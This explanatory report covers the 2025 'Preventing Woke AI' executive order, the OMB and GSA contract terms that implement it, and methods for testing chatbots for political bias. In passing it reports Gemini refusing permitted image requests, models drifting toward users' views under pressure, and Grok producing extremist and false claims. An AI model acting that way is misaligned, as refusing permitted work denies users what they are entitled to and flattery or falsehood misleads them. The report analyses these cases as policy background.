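# Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government: the 2025 executive order and how it is applied

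## What the July 2025 order requires

Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government," restricts which large language models US federal agencies may buy. President Donald Trump signed it on July 23, 2025. A large language model (LLM) is an AI model, trained on large amounts of varied data, that answers prompts in ordinary language; the chatbots ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok all run on LLMs. Under the order, agencies may buy only LLMs that meet two requirements, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, together called the Unbiased AI Principles. "Woke" is a mostly hostile word for progressive views on race, sex and gender, and the order's chief target is diversity, equity, and inclusion (DEI).

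Trump signed the order a few hours after the White House released America's AI Action Plan, its program for American dominance in AI, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars*. In the Plan, which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces, the administration recommended that the government contract only with frontier LLM developers whose systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias." The recommendation appears under a heading about free speech and American values, next to a proposal to delete references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from a federal framework for managing AI risk. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, said the order put the recommendation into effect.

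### How developers shape political answers

Much of the order depends on what developers build into a model, which they can do at several stages. A developer first trains the model to predict text from a vast collection, much of it from the internet, and the model picks up the writers' leanings without anyone having to choose them. Human annotators then check the model's responses, and the developer tunes the model toward the better ones. This stage involves choices because somebody writes the annotators' guidelines, and a guideline on how to handle a question about abortion, for example, reflects a judgment.

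A system prompt is applied after training and costs far less. It is a set of standing instructions that the developer's software adds to the user's prompt, often without the user seeing them. Filters act on the model's inputs or outputs. A filter that blocked criticism of one party's candidates but allowed criticism of the other's would bias a product without any change to the model. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), the memorandum in which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies how to carry out the order, lists all of these among the things an agency may ask a vendor about.

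In *Renée DiResta and Alan Rozenshtein on the 'Woke AI' Executive Order* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and DiResta, 2025), a podcast discussion a week after the signing, Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at Minnesota, expected the order to lead to changes in system prompts. He argued that a developer has limited control over a model that has taken in most of the internet, but can easily swap one system prompt for another and sell different ones to different customers. He added that he is not a machine learning engineer. His argument is weaker for tuning, which falls between training and system prompts, and Google attributed its own problems in 2024 to tuning.

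### The three incidents

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) opens with a statement of purpose that cites three incidents as evidence of ideology in AI, without naming any company or model. All three match events of early 2024, and the models involved are now several generations old.

The order's first example concerns pictures of Vikings, the Founding Fathers and the pope in which a model had altered the subjects' race or sex. The model was Google's Gemini, and Google turned off its pictures of people about three weeks after adding the image tool. In Google's public explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) wrote that the errors arose because Google had tuned the tool to show a range of people, since its users live all over the world, without allowing for requests where a range was plainly wrong. Sundar Pichai,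 the chief executive, called the biased responses "completely unacceptable" in a staff memo and promised new product guidelines, launch procedures and testing (Michigan Public, 2024).

People still disagree about whether the model's errors were intentional, which matters because the order's second principle depends partly on intent. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, a Trump adviser, called the result "100% intentional," according to an Associated Press story in The Star, *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government encourages tech giants* (2025). Google's co-founder Sergey Brin attributed it mostly to a lack of thorough testing, in remarks published by Fortune (2024). By Raghavan's account, Google chose to build in diversity but did not intend to get popes wrong, which partly supports both views. The order's statement that the model "was trained to prioritize DEI requirements at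 the cost of accuracy" fits the deliberate choice better than the unintended errors.

The second incident, in which a model "refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people" while complying for other races, is harder to trace to a particular model. Fox Business' *Racial bias in artificial intelligence* reports tests in which two chatbots behaved this way. Gemini's output described the model as "hesitant" because the media had historically favored white people's achievements. Microsoft's Copilot returned a request for a more descriptive prompt and still drew no white people after several rewordings. Meta AI complied, and ChatGPT drew planets, books and a DNA helix. Read literally, the order's phrase "another AI model" rules out Gemini and leaves Copilot. But Gemini's refusal was the one that made news, and in Fox Business' *Google apologizes after new Gemini AI refuses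 to show pictures* the product's head, Jack Krawczyk, conceded that its image generation was "missing the mark." Raghavan wrote that Google had never wanted Gemini to refuse pictures of any group. Microsoft did not answer Fox's request for comment. The White House's fact sheet for the signing, *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), repeats the other two incidents and omits this one.

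The third is a text answer in which Gemini said a user should not "misgender" someone, meaning refer to them as the wrong gender, even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. Gemini was answering a question about Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender celebrity, according to The Week's *Elon Musk slams Google over Gemini AI's answer on misgendering Caitlyn Jenner* (2024). Rather incoherently, the same reply also called the question complex and without an easy answer. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the rival chatbot Grok, took the reply as proof of bias at Google, but the Daily Dot reported that Grok had given one user nearly the same answer. Google's explanation that month concerned images, with only a general warning that Gemini could be unreliable on hot-button topics. The similarity between the two chatbots' answers is some evidence against a private agenda at Google and for similar training data, though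 one screenshot from each is weak evidence for either view.

### Which agencies and which models

The order's definition of "agency" covers the executive departments, the departments of the Army, Navy and Air Force, wholly owned government corporations, and independent establishments in the executive branch. Govinfo's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, the underlying statute, excludes the Postal Service and the Postal Regulatory Commission from that last group. It lists the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, in a paragraph the order does not cite. The definition does not cover Congress, the courts or the states.

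The order defines an LLM as a generative AI model trained on vast, diverse data that produces natural-language responses to prompts. This definition is an odd match for the three incidents the order cites, because two of them concern pictures, and Gemini's pictures came from Imagen 2, a separate image model. The order does not automatically apply to an agency that buys a pure image generator. Trump left OMB to list the factors agency heads use to decide whether to apply the principles to other kinds of AI and to LLMs that agencies build for themselves.

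The order's test applies only to the LLM that the government buys, so a company could, as Rozenshtein put it, sell a "Woke GPT" to the public and a different model to the government. The Action Plan's wording would instead apply the test to the developer, who would have to ensure that "their systems" are objective. The order's statement of purpose likewise says that the government should hesitate to regulate how models work in the private marketplace.

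Trump told OMB to make exceptions "as appropriate" for national security systems. OMB exempted them outright but encouraged agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable. NIST, the federal standards institute, defines the category to include systems for intelligence work, military command and weapons. A payroll or personnel system does not qualify merely because a military mission depends on it.

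### Truth-seeking and ideological neutrality

Under the truth-seeking principle, an LLM must answer truthfully when a user wants facts or analysis, put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The principle applies to the model's output regardless of the developer's intent, so a false answer caused by bad data violates it just as a deliberate falsehood does.

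Ideological neutrality is more complicated because its two sentences regulate different things. The first requires LLMs to be neutral between the parties and forbids them to "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI." This again concerns a model's output, although "manipulate" suggests intent. The second concerns developers' conduct, and says they may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs. An ideological lean that a model picked up from the internet, without anyone choosing it, does not breach the second sentence but might breach the first.

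Early readers of the order disagreed sharply about its burden, probably because its demand on outputs differs from its rule on intent. Jim Secreto, a Commerce Department official under President Biden, was thinking of the demand on outputs when he told the Associated Press that companies would find compliance extremely difficult, since models reflect all the contradictions in their data. Neil Chilson, a Republican and former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, had the rule on intent in mind when he called the order "pretty light touch." OpenAI thought its existing work on making ChatGPT objective already met the requirements.

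The order does not define "DEI" or "woke" in its list of definitions, as Rozenshtein and his fellow guest Renée DiResta pointed out. The statement of purpose does describe what DEI includes in AI (for example, distorting facts about race or sex, or incorporating concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism), but that passage is a preamble, and the binding sections never refer back to it. Rozenshtein guessed, without inside information, that different people wrote the two parts. Vendors therefore have little guidance on whether "unconscious bias" is a dogma or a topic in psychology.

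### The exception for visible judgments

The ban on encoding judgments exempts those "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user." The first part covers judgments the user asks for, such as a one-sided answer to a speechwriter who requests the best case against a carbon tax. The second part covers judgments the user did not ask for but can easily find out about.

Section 4 then makes the exception a practical way to comply. It required OMB's guidance to let vendors satisfy the second principle by disclosing the LLM's system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other relevant documentation, and to avoid, where practicable, demanding model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or other sensitive technical data. Section 4 describes the second principle as a requirement "to be transparent about ideological judgments," which is much milder than a requirement to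 make no such judgments. Chilson concluded that the order "doesn't even prohibit an ideological agenda," and Rozenshtein concluded that a vendor who discloses its system prompt counts as neutral.

Both claims go a little too far. The exception applies to the sentence about developers, but not to the sentence about manipulated responses or to the truth-seeking principle. Developers can also encode judgments outside the system prompt. Rozenshtein blamed Gemini's altered images of the Founding Fathers on a crude instruction in the prompt, and if he was right, publishing the prompt would have exposed the cause. But Raghavan wrote that the fault lay in tuning, in which case the prompt might have shown users nothing, and Google would have needed to disclose its specifications or test results instead.

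### Contract terms and remedies

The order works through contracts. Each new federal contract for an LLM after OMB's guidance must include a term requiring the model to comply with the Unbiased AI Principles, to the extent the law allows. Agencies must also revise existing contracts, though only where this is practicable and consistent with the contract's own terms, and they had 90 days from the guidance to adopt procedures. (The clause that the General Services Administration brought into effect in October 2026 drops most of the order's wording.)

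When a model falls short, the vendor gets a reasonable period to fix the problem. If the agency then terminates the contract for noncompliance, the vendor pays the costs of decommissioning the model. The order does not set the length of the period, list the costs covered, or require agencies to terminate. It also directs OMB to account for technical limitations, avoid over-prescription, and give vendors latitude to comply in different ways.

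Nobody outside the government can enforce the order in court, because its closing provisions include the usual disclaimer that it creates no right enforceable against the United States. A citizen who gets a slanted answer from an agency's chatbot cannot sue under the order, and neither can a company that loses a contract to a rival with a slanted model. Free-speech objections to the order are separate because they rest on the Constitution.

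### A hidden instruction and a disclosed one

Suppose a vendor supplies an agency with a chatbot whose system prompt includes this instruction: when users ask about the minimum wage, present the case for raising it as the stronger one and keep the objections brief. An analyst asks for a summary of the debate, and the answer favors an increase.

If the vendor keeps the prompt hidden, it breaches the second principle, ideological neutrality. The encoding was intentional because someone wrote the instruction, and it was partisan because the instruction takes a side in a dispute between the parties. The analyst asked for a summary, not advocacy, and could not see the instruction. An instruction to favor leaving the wage alone would breach the principle for the same reasons.

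If the vendor publishes the prompt and links to it in the chat window, the exception applies because the judgment behind the answer is now readily accessible to the analyst, even though the answer itself is unchanged. The case is harder if the vendor gives the prompt to the agency's contracting office and the analyst never sees it. Section 4 suggests that this is enough, since it calls for disclosure without specifying a recipient, but the principle itself refers to the end user, which suggests that it is not.

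A vendor that publishes its instructions in full must still satisfy the truth-seeking principle. If the instruction causes the model to present contested evidence on job losses as settled, linking to it will not fix the problem. Something similar happened with Grok, whose system prompts xAI publishes. DiResta recounted that in July 2025, one of these prompts told the model not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Grok was soon calling itself "MechaHitler." Disclosure helped outsiders connect the instruction to the outputs, but it did not make the outputs more truthful.

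Once the agency complains, the vendor with the hidden instruction can cure its breach of the rule on developers by deleting the instruction or publishing it. It risks losing the contract and paying decommissioning costs only if it does neither.

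## What agencies must ask of vendors and write into contracts

A vendor can keep a partisan system prompt hidden only if its customers don't ask to see it. OMB memorandum M-26-04, which Director Russell Vought issued on December 11, 2025, sets out what agencies must ask for. The order had given OMB 120 days to issue the memorandum, and OMB took 141.

Vought's memorandum restates the two principles almost word for word but drops "such as DEI" from the phrase about ideological dogmas. It applies to every LLM that a covered agency buys, however the agency deploys or modifies it. Agencies do not have to apply the memorandum to models they obtain under a free, open-source license, although they should check those models against the principles before using them. The memorandum also does not cover a contractor's incidental use of AI, such as an employee drafting emails with a chatbot that the contract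 does not call for. The other exclusions concern work that is not really purchasing, such as regulating private companies' AI, investigating an AI provider, or developing test methods for general use.

Vought told agencies that buy image or voice generators to follow the guidance on documentation requirements "where practicable." An image generator like the one that produced Gemini's pictures of Vikings is therefore subject to a looser rule than a chatbot. An agency that develops its own LLM should document how it trained and tested the model.

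Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing procedures so that LLM contracts include terms on compliance with the principles. The procedures also had to give agency staff a way to report outputs that violate the principles. The memorandum expires in December 2027, two years after it was issued, unless OMB's director extends it.

### Two levels of disclosure

In every solicitation for an LLM, an agency must request four things from the vendor:

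- an acceptable use policy, in which the developer sets out appropriate and inappropriate uses;
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarizes the training process, the known risks and the model's test scores;
- resources for users, such as tutorials and developer guides;
- a way for users to tell the vendor about outputs that violate the principles, for which a general inbox is enough.

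The system prompt is not on this list, although the order lists it first among the disclosures a vendor can make to satisfy the neutrality principle. An agency that asked for only the four required items might not learn that its chatbot had instructions to favor one side on the minimum wage.

If an agency needs more assurance for its intended use, it may request a second list of information, which includes system prompts. It can ask what the developer did to make outputs factual, which outputs the filters block, whether anyone changed the model to comply with a foreign government's rules, and for the methods and results of the vendor's bias tests. A vendor that resells another company's model may also have to disclose what it added, such as its own filters or further tuning.

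Vought gave some guidance on when the second list is appropriate. Agencies may decide that a public-facing model needs more documentation. For a tool that summarizes cybersecurity incidents, truth-seeking will probably matter more than ideological neutrality. Agencies should also take into account that resellers often know less than developers.

Agencies should also label the relevant requirements as material to the vendor's eligibility and to payment. Vought says this would support termination for default when a vendor refuses to correct a problem. A buyer generally cannot end a contract over a trivial failure, and the label makes it harder for a vendor accused of political bias to call the failure trivial, because the vendor agreed in advance that the term matters. The label may also increase a vendor's liability for false statements. Under the False Claims Act, which Vought did not mention,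 a contractor that knowingly makes a false statement material to a payment can owe three times the government's loss.

### Self-evaluation and existing contracts

In the Lawfare article *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Merve Hickok (2026) welcomed the principles but argued that the memorandum lets vendors evaluate themselves. Her organization, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, has pressed OMB for years to require independent evaluation. She pointed out that developers can tune their models to score well on popular benchmarks, and that the memorandum sets no minimum level of detail for the cards. xAI's card for Grok 4.1, for example, did not contain the word "bias."

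The memorandum supplements an earlier OMB memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, which Hickok says does require independent evaluation. Agencies may also ask vendors for their test methods and for tools that let agencies run their own comparisons. But these requests are optional, and Hickok is right that the four mandatory items include no outside check on what the vendor reports.

She also objected that complaints about a model go to its vendor, which has a conflict of interest. This is not quite right for agency staff, because agencies must also set up their own reporting process. Members of the public who use an agency's chatbot are not guaranteed access to one.

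Her objection about existing contracts is harder to answer. Agencies should modify these only "to the extent practicable," which Hickok called "a massive loophole" because most of the major developers already had federal contracts. Under the memorandum, agencies should make the change before they exercise any option to extend a contract, but that could still take a long time. xAI signed an 18-month contract in September 2025, so its original terms could last until about March 2027, some nine months before the memorandum expires.

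### Three versions of the GSA clause

Many agencies buy through contracts that the General Services Administration (GSA) runs, so GSA's standard terms can affect all of them. In 2026 GSA wrote the principles into clause 552.239-7001, which is mostly about protecting government data. The neutrality terms changed considerably between the first draft and the final version.

GSA published the first draft in March. Under GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a contractor had to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that its AI system followed both principles. The draft named DEI as an example of an ideological dogma, as the order does. But it omitted the order's exception for judgments that users ask for or can readily see. A vendor that published its minimum-wage instruction would have satisfied that part of the order and still breached the draft. (The draft also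 barred AI systems from refusing requests on the basis of the vendor's own policies, which raises separate legal questions.)

The June draft was narrower in scope, covering only LLMs that process government data, and Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes that GSA removed the reference to DEI. However, passages in the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) show that the draft was stricter in one respect, because contractors now had to "ensure" compliance, with no mention of commercial efforts. GSA also listed ways a contractor might embed partisan judgments, including the selection of training data, fine-tuning and system prompts.

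GSA issued the final clause as a class deviation, meaning a change to its acquisition rules for a whole class of contracts before formal rulemaking. It took effect on October 19, 2026, though contracting officers could use it earlier. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reported that the final clause no longer bans embedding partisan or ideological judgments. Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure an LLM that prioritizes "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity." The clause keeps the requirement to acknowledge uncertainty but drops the flat requirement that the LLM "must be truthful."

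| | March draft | June draft | October clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of duty | "Commercial efforts" | "Must ensure" | "Reasonable efforts" |
| Facts | Truthful answers | Truthful answers | Accuracy and objectivity as priorities |
| Neutral, nonpartisan tool | Yes, with DEI as an example of a dogma | Yes, without naming DEI | No such duty |
| Ban on embedding partisan judgments | Yes | Yes, with a list of methods | No |
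| Government's right to suspend use | Until the contractor fixes the problem | Until the contractor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Vendor's decommissioning costs | No cap | Cap left for each contracting officer to fill in | Cap of 25% of the affected order |

GSA's final AI contract clause applies where an LLM is a material feature of what the government is buying, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). It does not apply to AI that a contractor uses only internally. Contractors have 72 hours to report a material violation.

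GSA's revised clause keeps several terms on political bias. Contractors must still provide, on request, documentation and testing methods tied to the "unbiased AI principles," even though GSA cut the list of those principles from the clause (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah'*). They must tell the government within seven days about a material change that materially increases bias in a model's output or makes it less truthful. The government may also run automated tests for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content."

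The right to suspend use is broader than in either draft, where it lasted only until the contractor had dealt with the problem. An agency can test a model for ideological content and stop using it if it dislikes the result, even though the vendor has not breached any duty to be neutral. Suspension may therefore become the practical remedy for political bias under GSA contracts, since terminating for cause requires a breach of some other term.

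### What contractors said they could not do

Most of the industry's objections to the June draft came from companies that sell access to models they did not build. An integrator, for instance, licenses a developer's model, adds a system prompt and reference documents, and sells the result to an agency. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of federal contractors, argued that a model's neutrality depends mainly on its training data and weights, which an integrator cannot change. An integrator could configure its own additions correctly and still have to pay decommissioning costs because the underlying model was not neutral.

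The Coalition called the truthfulness requirement unachievable because every current LLM makes some factual errors. It asked for a standard of "commercially reasonable efforts" instead. It also objected that "neutral, nonpartisan" and "ideological dogmas" have no testable meaning, so two contracting officers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. It asked GSA to replace these terms with objective criteria or an established evaluation framework.

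Palantir, whose platform gives customers access to other companies' models, wanted GSA to withdraw the proposal. The company said that making it responsible for those models rested on "a fundamentally flawed and irrational assumption" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). It also argued that GSA had no independent authority to issue a governmentwide rule. At a public session in July, Menaka Kalaskar, the head of Palantir's government contracts team, said that agencies might have to buy AI through contracts outside GSA if the rule went ahead as written (FedScoop, 2026).

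These objections to requiring neutral outputs are persuasive, because a contractor cannot guarantee how another company's model will answer every political question. OMB also acknowledges in its memorandum that resellers have less information and control. The objections are much less persuasive against the ban on intentionally embedding partisan judgments, because a contractor knows what it has written into its own system prompt. The Coalition suggested limiting liability to noncompliance connected with the contractor's "own configuration, action, or omission." GSA could have adopted that suggestion and kept the ban, but it removed the ban along with the requirement for neutral outputs.

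Industry pressure probably explains much of the change. Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, reported that the final language included changes industry groups had requested, and a GSA spokesperson told Will that the agency was incorporating feedback to improve "commercial workability." But GSA did not expect to publish a line-by-line list of changes, so its reason for dropping this ban can only be inferred.

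### How the liability cap works

Under the March draft, a contractor that lost its contract for violating the principles owed all reasonable decommissioning costs. The June draft made the contractor liable only if it failed to fix the problem after specific written notice, and required the government to share enough information for the contractor to understand the complaint. It also capped this liability but left the percentage blank, which the Coalition said would prevent bidders from estimating their risk. GSA then set the cap at 25% of the affected task or delivery order (a purchase that an agency makes under a larger contract).

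Suppose an agency terminates a $4 million order for cause and faces $1.5 million in decommissioning costs. The vendor pays at most 25% of the order's value, which is $1 million, and the agency pays the remaining $500,000. If the costs were $600,000, the vendor would pay the full amount.

The cap depends on the price of the order, so it offers an agency little protection when a vendor sells its model for almost nothing, as several have done. xAI's contract charged 42 cents per agency, according to Hickok, and OpenAI's charged $1. If an agency placed a 42-cent order under the new clause, the vendor would be liable for at most about ten cents, however much the agency had to spend on removing the model.

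### Terms at other agencies

The Pentagon still refers to the principles by name. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a memorandum that John Tenaglia, the Pentagon's contracting policy chief, issued on October 20, 2026, the day after GSA's clause took effect. The memorandum includes three templates. The first helps the office that needs the AI choose which disclosures to require, the second is solicitation language that lists the documents vendors must submit, and the third is contract language. Tenaglia wrote that compliance with the White House directives is mandatory, but he let Pentagon components tailor the templates to the context and risk of each purchase. The templates matter most for the Pentagon's ordinary business systems, since OMB exempted national security systems.

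The Energy Department's Acquisition Letter 2026-05, of May 8, 2026, gives contracting officers a ready-made clause for purchases in which AI is a predominant function. By default, a model must not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint." The contractor must test for bias, using paired prompts where feasible, and confirm each year that the system still complies. If the contractor fails to correct a material problem within the time allowed, the department can withhold payment, suspend features of the product, record the failure in the contractor's performance evaluation or terminate the contract.

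The Energy Department's clause allows a one-sided answer when the user asks for one. Like GSA's March draft, it has no exception for judgments that the vendor merely discloses. The clause does not yet apply to the management and operating contracts under which outside organizations run the department's laboratories, because the department found the rules hard to apply to research.

The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) cited the order and the OMB memorandum when it announced five new AI clauses. Their subjects include transparency and continuous testing, but none has neutrality in its title. A vendor that sells the same chatbot to all these agencies could therefore have to provide the Energy Department with a politically balanced product but make only reasonable efforts at accuracy for a GSA customer.

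### Whether GSA's clause satisfies the order

A contract containing only GSA's October clause would probably fall short of the executive order. The order calls for a term requiring the LLM to comply with both principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. GSA's clause covers most of truth-seeking, but it requires only effort from the vendor, and it does not require ideological neutrality. The right to test for ideological content does not fill this gap, because the vendor promises nothing about the results. The clause also departs from the order by capping liability, since the order charges decommissioning costs to the vendor without a limit.

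GSA can argue that its clause meets OMB's requirement, but the argument is strained. The order told OMB to avoid over-prescription, and OMB asks only for contract requirements "addressing compliance" with the principles, which is looser than requiring compliance. The surviving duty to hand over documents about the principles arguably addresses compliance. But a contractor could document its methods for detecting partisan bias, admit that the bias is there, and still satisfy the clause.

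Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, said "Hallelujah" to the removal of most references to the principles, but acknowledged to Will that GSA can do only so much while the executive order stands. She thought the changes reflected "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually." Agencies that buy through GSA can reduce the conflict by adding their own neutrality term to each order they place, as the Energy Department's clause would let its contracting officers do. GSA will have another chance to resolve the conflict in the formal rulemaking that must follow the class deviation.

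### Enforcement

Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for selling the government a model that is not truth-seeking were "pretty harsh." In March 2026 Hickok wrote that the administration had not yet imposed any, and gave Grok as an example. A coalition that included her organization had warned OMB that Grok violated the order, citing outputs that promoted claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and repeated Holocaust denial talking points. The administration kept expanding its use of the model, including on a Pentagon platform open to more than three million people.

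Grok is a useful test of even-handed enforcement because the administration's critics complained about it and its maker, Elon Musk, had accused Google of bias. If Hickok's examples are accurate, they are at least as serious under the truth-seeking principle as the Gemini errors the order cites. But her article appeared only two weeks after the memorandum's deadline for agency procedures, so the lack of penalties by then is weak evidence of how agencies would use their new contract terms.

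The October reports by Will and Harper on the GSA and Pentagon terms mention no vendor that had lost a contract or paid decommissioning costs under the order. The reports were not about enforcement, so an agency may have acted without their mentioning it.

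## How to test a model for political bias

An agency needs evidence of bias to penalize a vendor for a biased model, but neither the order nor OMB's memorandum sets a test or a passing score. Agencies may ask vendors for the results of their bias tests, and GSA's clause lets the government run its own, but whoever runs the tests must decide what to measure. Andrew Hall of Stanford complained in *AI's Political Architecture* that the administration's mandate gave no guidance on how to define or measure ideological bias.

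One simple approach is to give a model a political quiz written for people and see where its answers fall on a partisan scale. Researchers gave such quizzes to seven chatbots for Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* and found that only Grok had changed much as politics in Washington shifted. But OpenAI argued in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) that multiple-choice tests cover only "a narrow slice of everyday use." The methods below score ordinary written answers instead.

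### Asking people to rate the slant

A tester can ask several models political questions, remove the models' names from the answers, and have Democrats and Republicans judge which way each answer leans. Comparing the ratings by party shows whether both groups see the same slant.

Sean Westwood of Dartmouth ran a large study of this kind with Hall and Justin Grimmer, also of Stanford. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. Westwood's Polarization Research Lab reports in *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) that 10,007 Americans made 180,126 evaluations, about 18 each, comparing the models' answers head to head. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned toward Democratic views. They saw Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most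 slanted. On 18 of the 30 questions, people rated nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning.

The agreement between Democrats and Republicans is the study's most persuasive result, because it is hard to explain by Republican grievance. But the method measures perception. Readers may mistake an accurate but unwelcome answer for a slanted one, and a model's score can change because public opinion has shifted. The researchers respond that their topics mostly involve trade-offs between values, which facts cannot settle.

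### Classifying the arguments in an answer

In one test, the tester asks the model policy questions, such as whether states should keep the death penalty, without hinting at a preferred answer. The tester then sorts each answer by whether it contains only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning arguments, or both. The model's score is the share of its answers in each category.

The Washington Post published a test of this kind by Kevin Schaul on June 24, 2026. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the figures for all six models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one answer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% of its answers and both sides' arguments in 57%. xAI's Grok 4.3 gave only left-leaning arguments in 40% of its answers, but it also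 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the outlier, with both sides' arguments in 93% of its answers and only the left's in 7%. The share of answers with only left-leaning arguments was 70% for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and 50% for Arya, from the right-wing platform Gab.

These percentages could come from as few as 30 questions. With 30 questions, Claude and Grok would differ by only one answer, but the gap between Gemini and GPT-5.5 would still be far too wide for one or two answers to explain. The categories are also coarse, so an answer that gives one side four paragraphs and the other a sentence could count as covering both.

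### Paired prompts

A paired-prompt test makes the same request from opposing political sides and compares the two answers. A tester might ask for an essay defending the Democrats' healthcare policy, then for one defending the Republicans'. A grader, usually another LLM, reads both and judges whether the model put equal effort into them.

*Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), by Claude's maker, Anthropic, describes the best-documented version of this test. The company says it ran 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, with tasks ranging from persuasive essays to funny stories. Its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two responses in each pair were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and bullet points for the other would score low. The grader also recorded how often a model refused a request and how often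 it acknowledged opposing views.

In Anthropic's test, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness and Grok 4 scored 96%. Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 95% and 94%, GPT-5 scored 89%, and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. Anthropic considered the top four about equal. The fact that two rivals' models scored higher than Anthropic's counts in the test's favor. However, Anthropic chose the prompts and the definition of bias, and it trains its models toward that definition.

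Anthropic's even-handedness scores have since risen. In April, its *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reported 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. In September, its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 described that model as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5. On October 14, the company reported 99% for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026).

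The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site, searched five Anthropic pages for the number of pairs, the grader and the margin of error behind the 99%, and found none of them. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell how much of the rise came from better models and how much from changes to the test. The site also ran 36 pairs of its own, with graders from outside Anthropic. Sonnet 5.5 passed 35 or 36, depending on the grader, and Haiku 5.5 passed 34 or 35. These results are consistent with Anthropic's figure but cannot confirm it, because a model with a true rate of about 90% could plausibly pass all 36.

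### OpenAI's evaluation

OpenAI tests its own models differently. It wrote about 500 prompts, covering 100 topics in five wordings each, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 thinking then graded the answers for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view;
- amplifying the user's view;
- presenting political opinions as the model's own;
- covering one side of a contested issue when the user had not asked for that;
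- refusing a political question without a valid reason.

Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower scores mean less bias. OpenAI reported worst-case scores of 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, both older models, and said the GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Those responses include recipes and computer code, so the rate among political answers would be higher. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 5.75% of US conversations on the company's consumer app touched on politics, policy or social issues. If ChatGPT's share were similar, the rate among its political answers would be below 0.2%, still far lower than the 80% that the Post found for a later OpenAI model. Either the two tests count different things as bias, or ChatGPT's users rarely ask the kind of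 question that the Post asked.

OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), revised on October 20, refers to the 2025 evaluation and gives no newer score.

### One model, two results

Suppose a tester picks ten issues, including the minimum wage, gun control and school vouchers. For the paired-prompt test, the tester asks the model for a persuasive essay on each side of each issue, 20 essays in all. On nine issues, the model writes two equally thorough essays. On the tenth, it fills one essay with caveats and argues the other confidently, so it scores 90% for even-handedness.

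The tester then asks ten single questions on the same issues, such as "Should Congress raise the minimum wage?" Seven answers give only left-leaning arguments, two give both sides, and one gives only right-leaning arguments. By this measure the model leans left 70% of the time.

Both results are correct. The model will argue for either side on request, but it usually favors the left when the user doesn't specify a side. Claude's published scores show a milder form of this pattern. A model could also cover both sides of every open question but refuse to write one party's essays.

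An agency should choose the test that resembles its own use of the model. Paired prompts suit an office that drafts speeches and op-eds on request, while single questions suit an analyst who wants a summary of a debate. Single questions probably also test more directly for what the order prohibits, because its ban on encoded judgments exempts judgments that the user prompts.

### How a test can mislead

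The choice of test can reverse model rankings. A benchmark from Vetto uses 54 scenarios in which simulated users with varied political views pressure the model. Models fail mostly by drifting toward the user's opinion. Gemini 3.1 Pro, by far the most balanced model in the Post's test, came last on Vetto's benchmark.

| Developer | Anthropic's test, 2025: even-handed pairs | Post's test, 2026: answers with only left-leaning arguments | Vetto's test: scenarios passed on one try |
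|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 97% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 30% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
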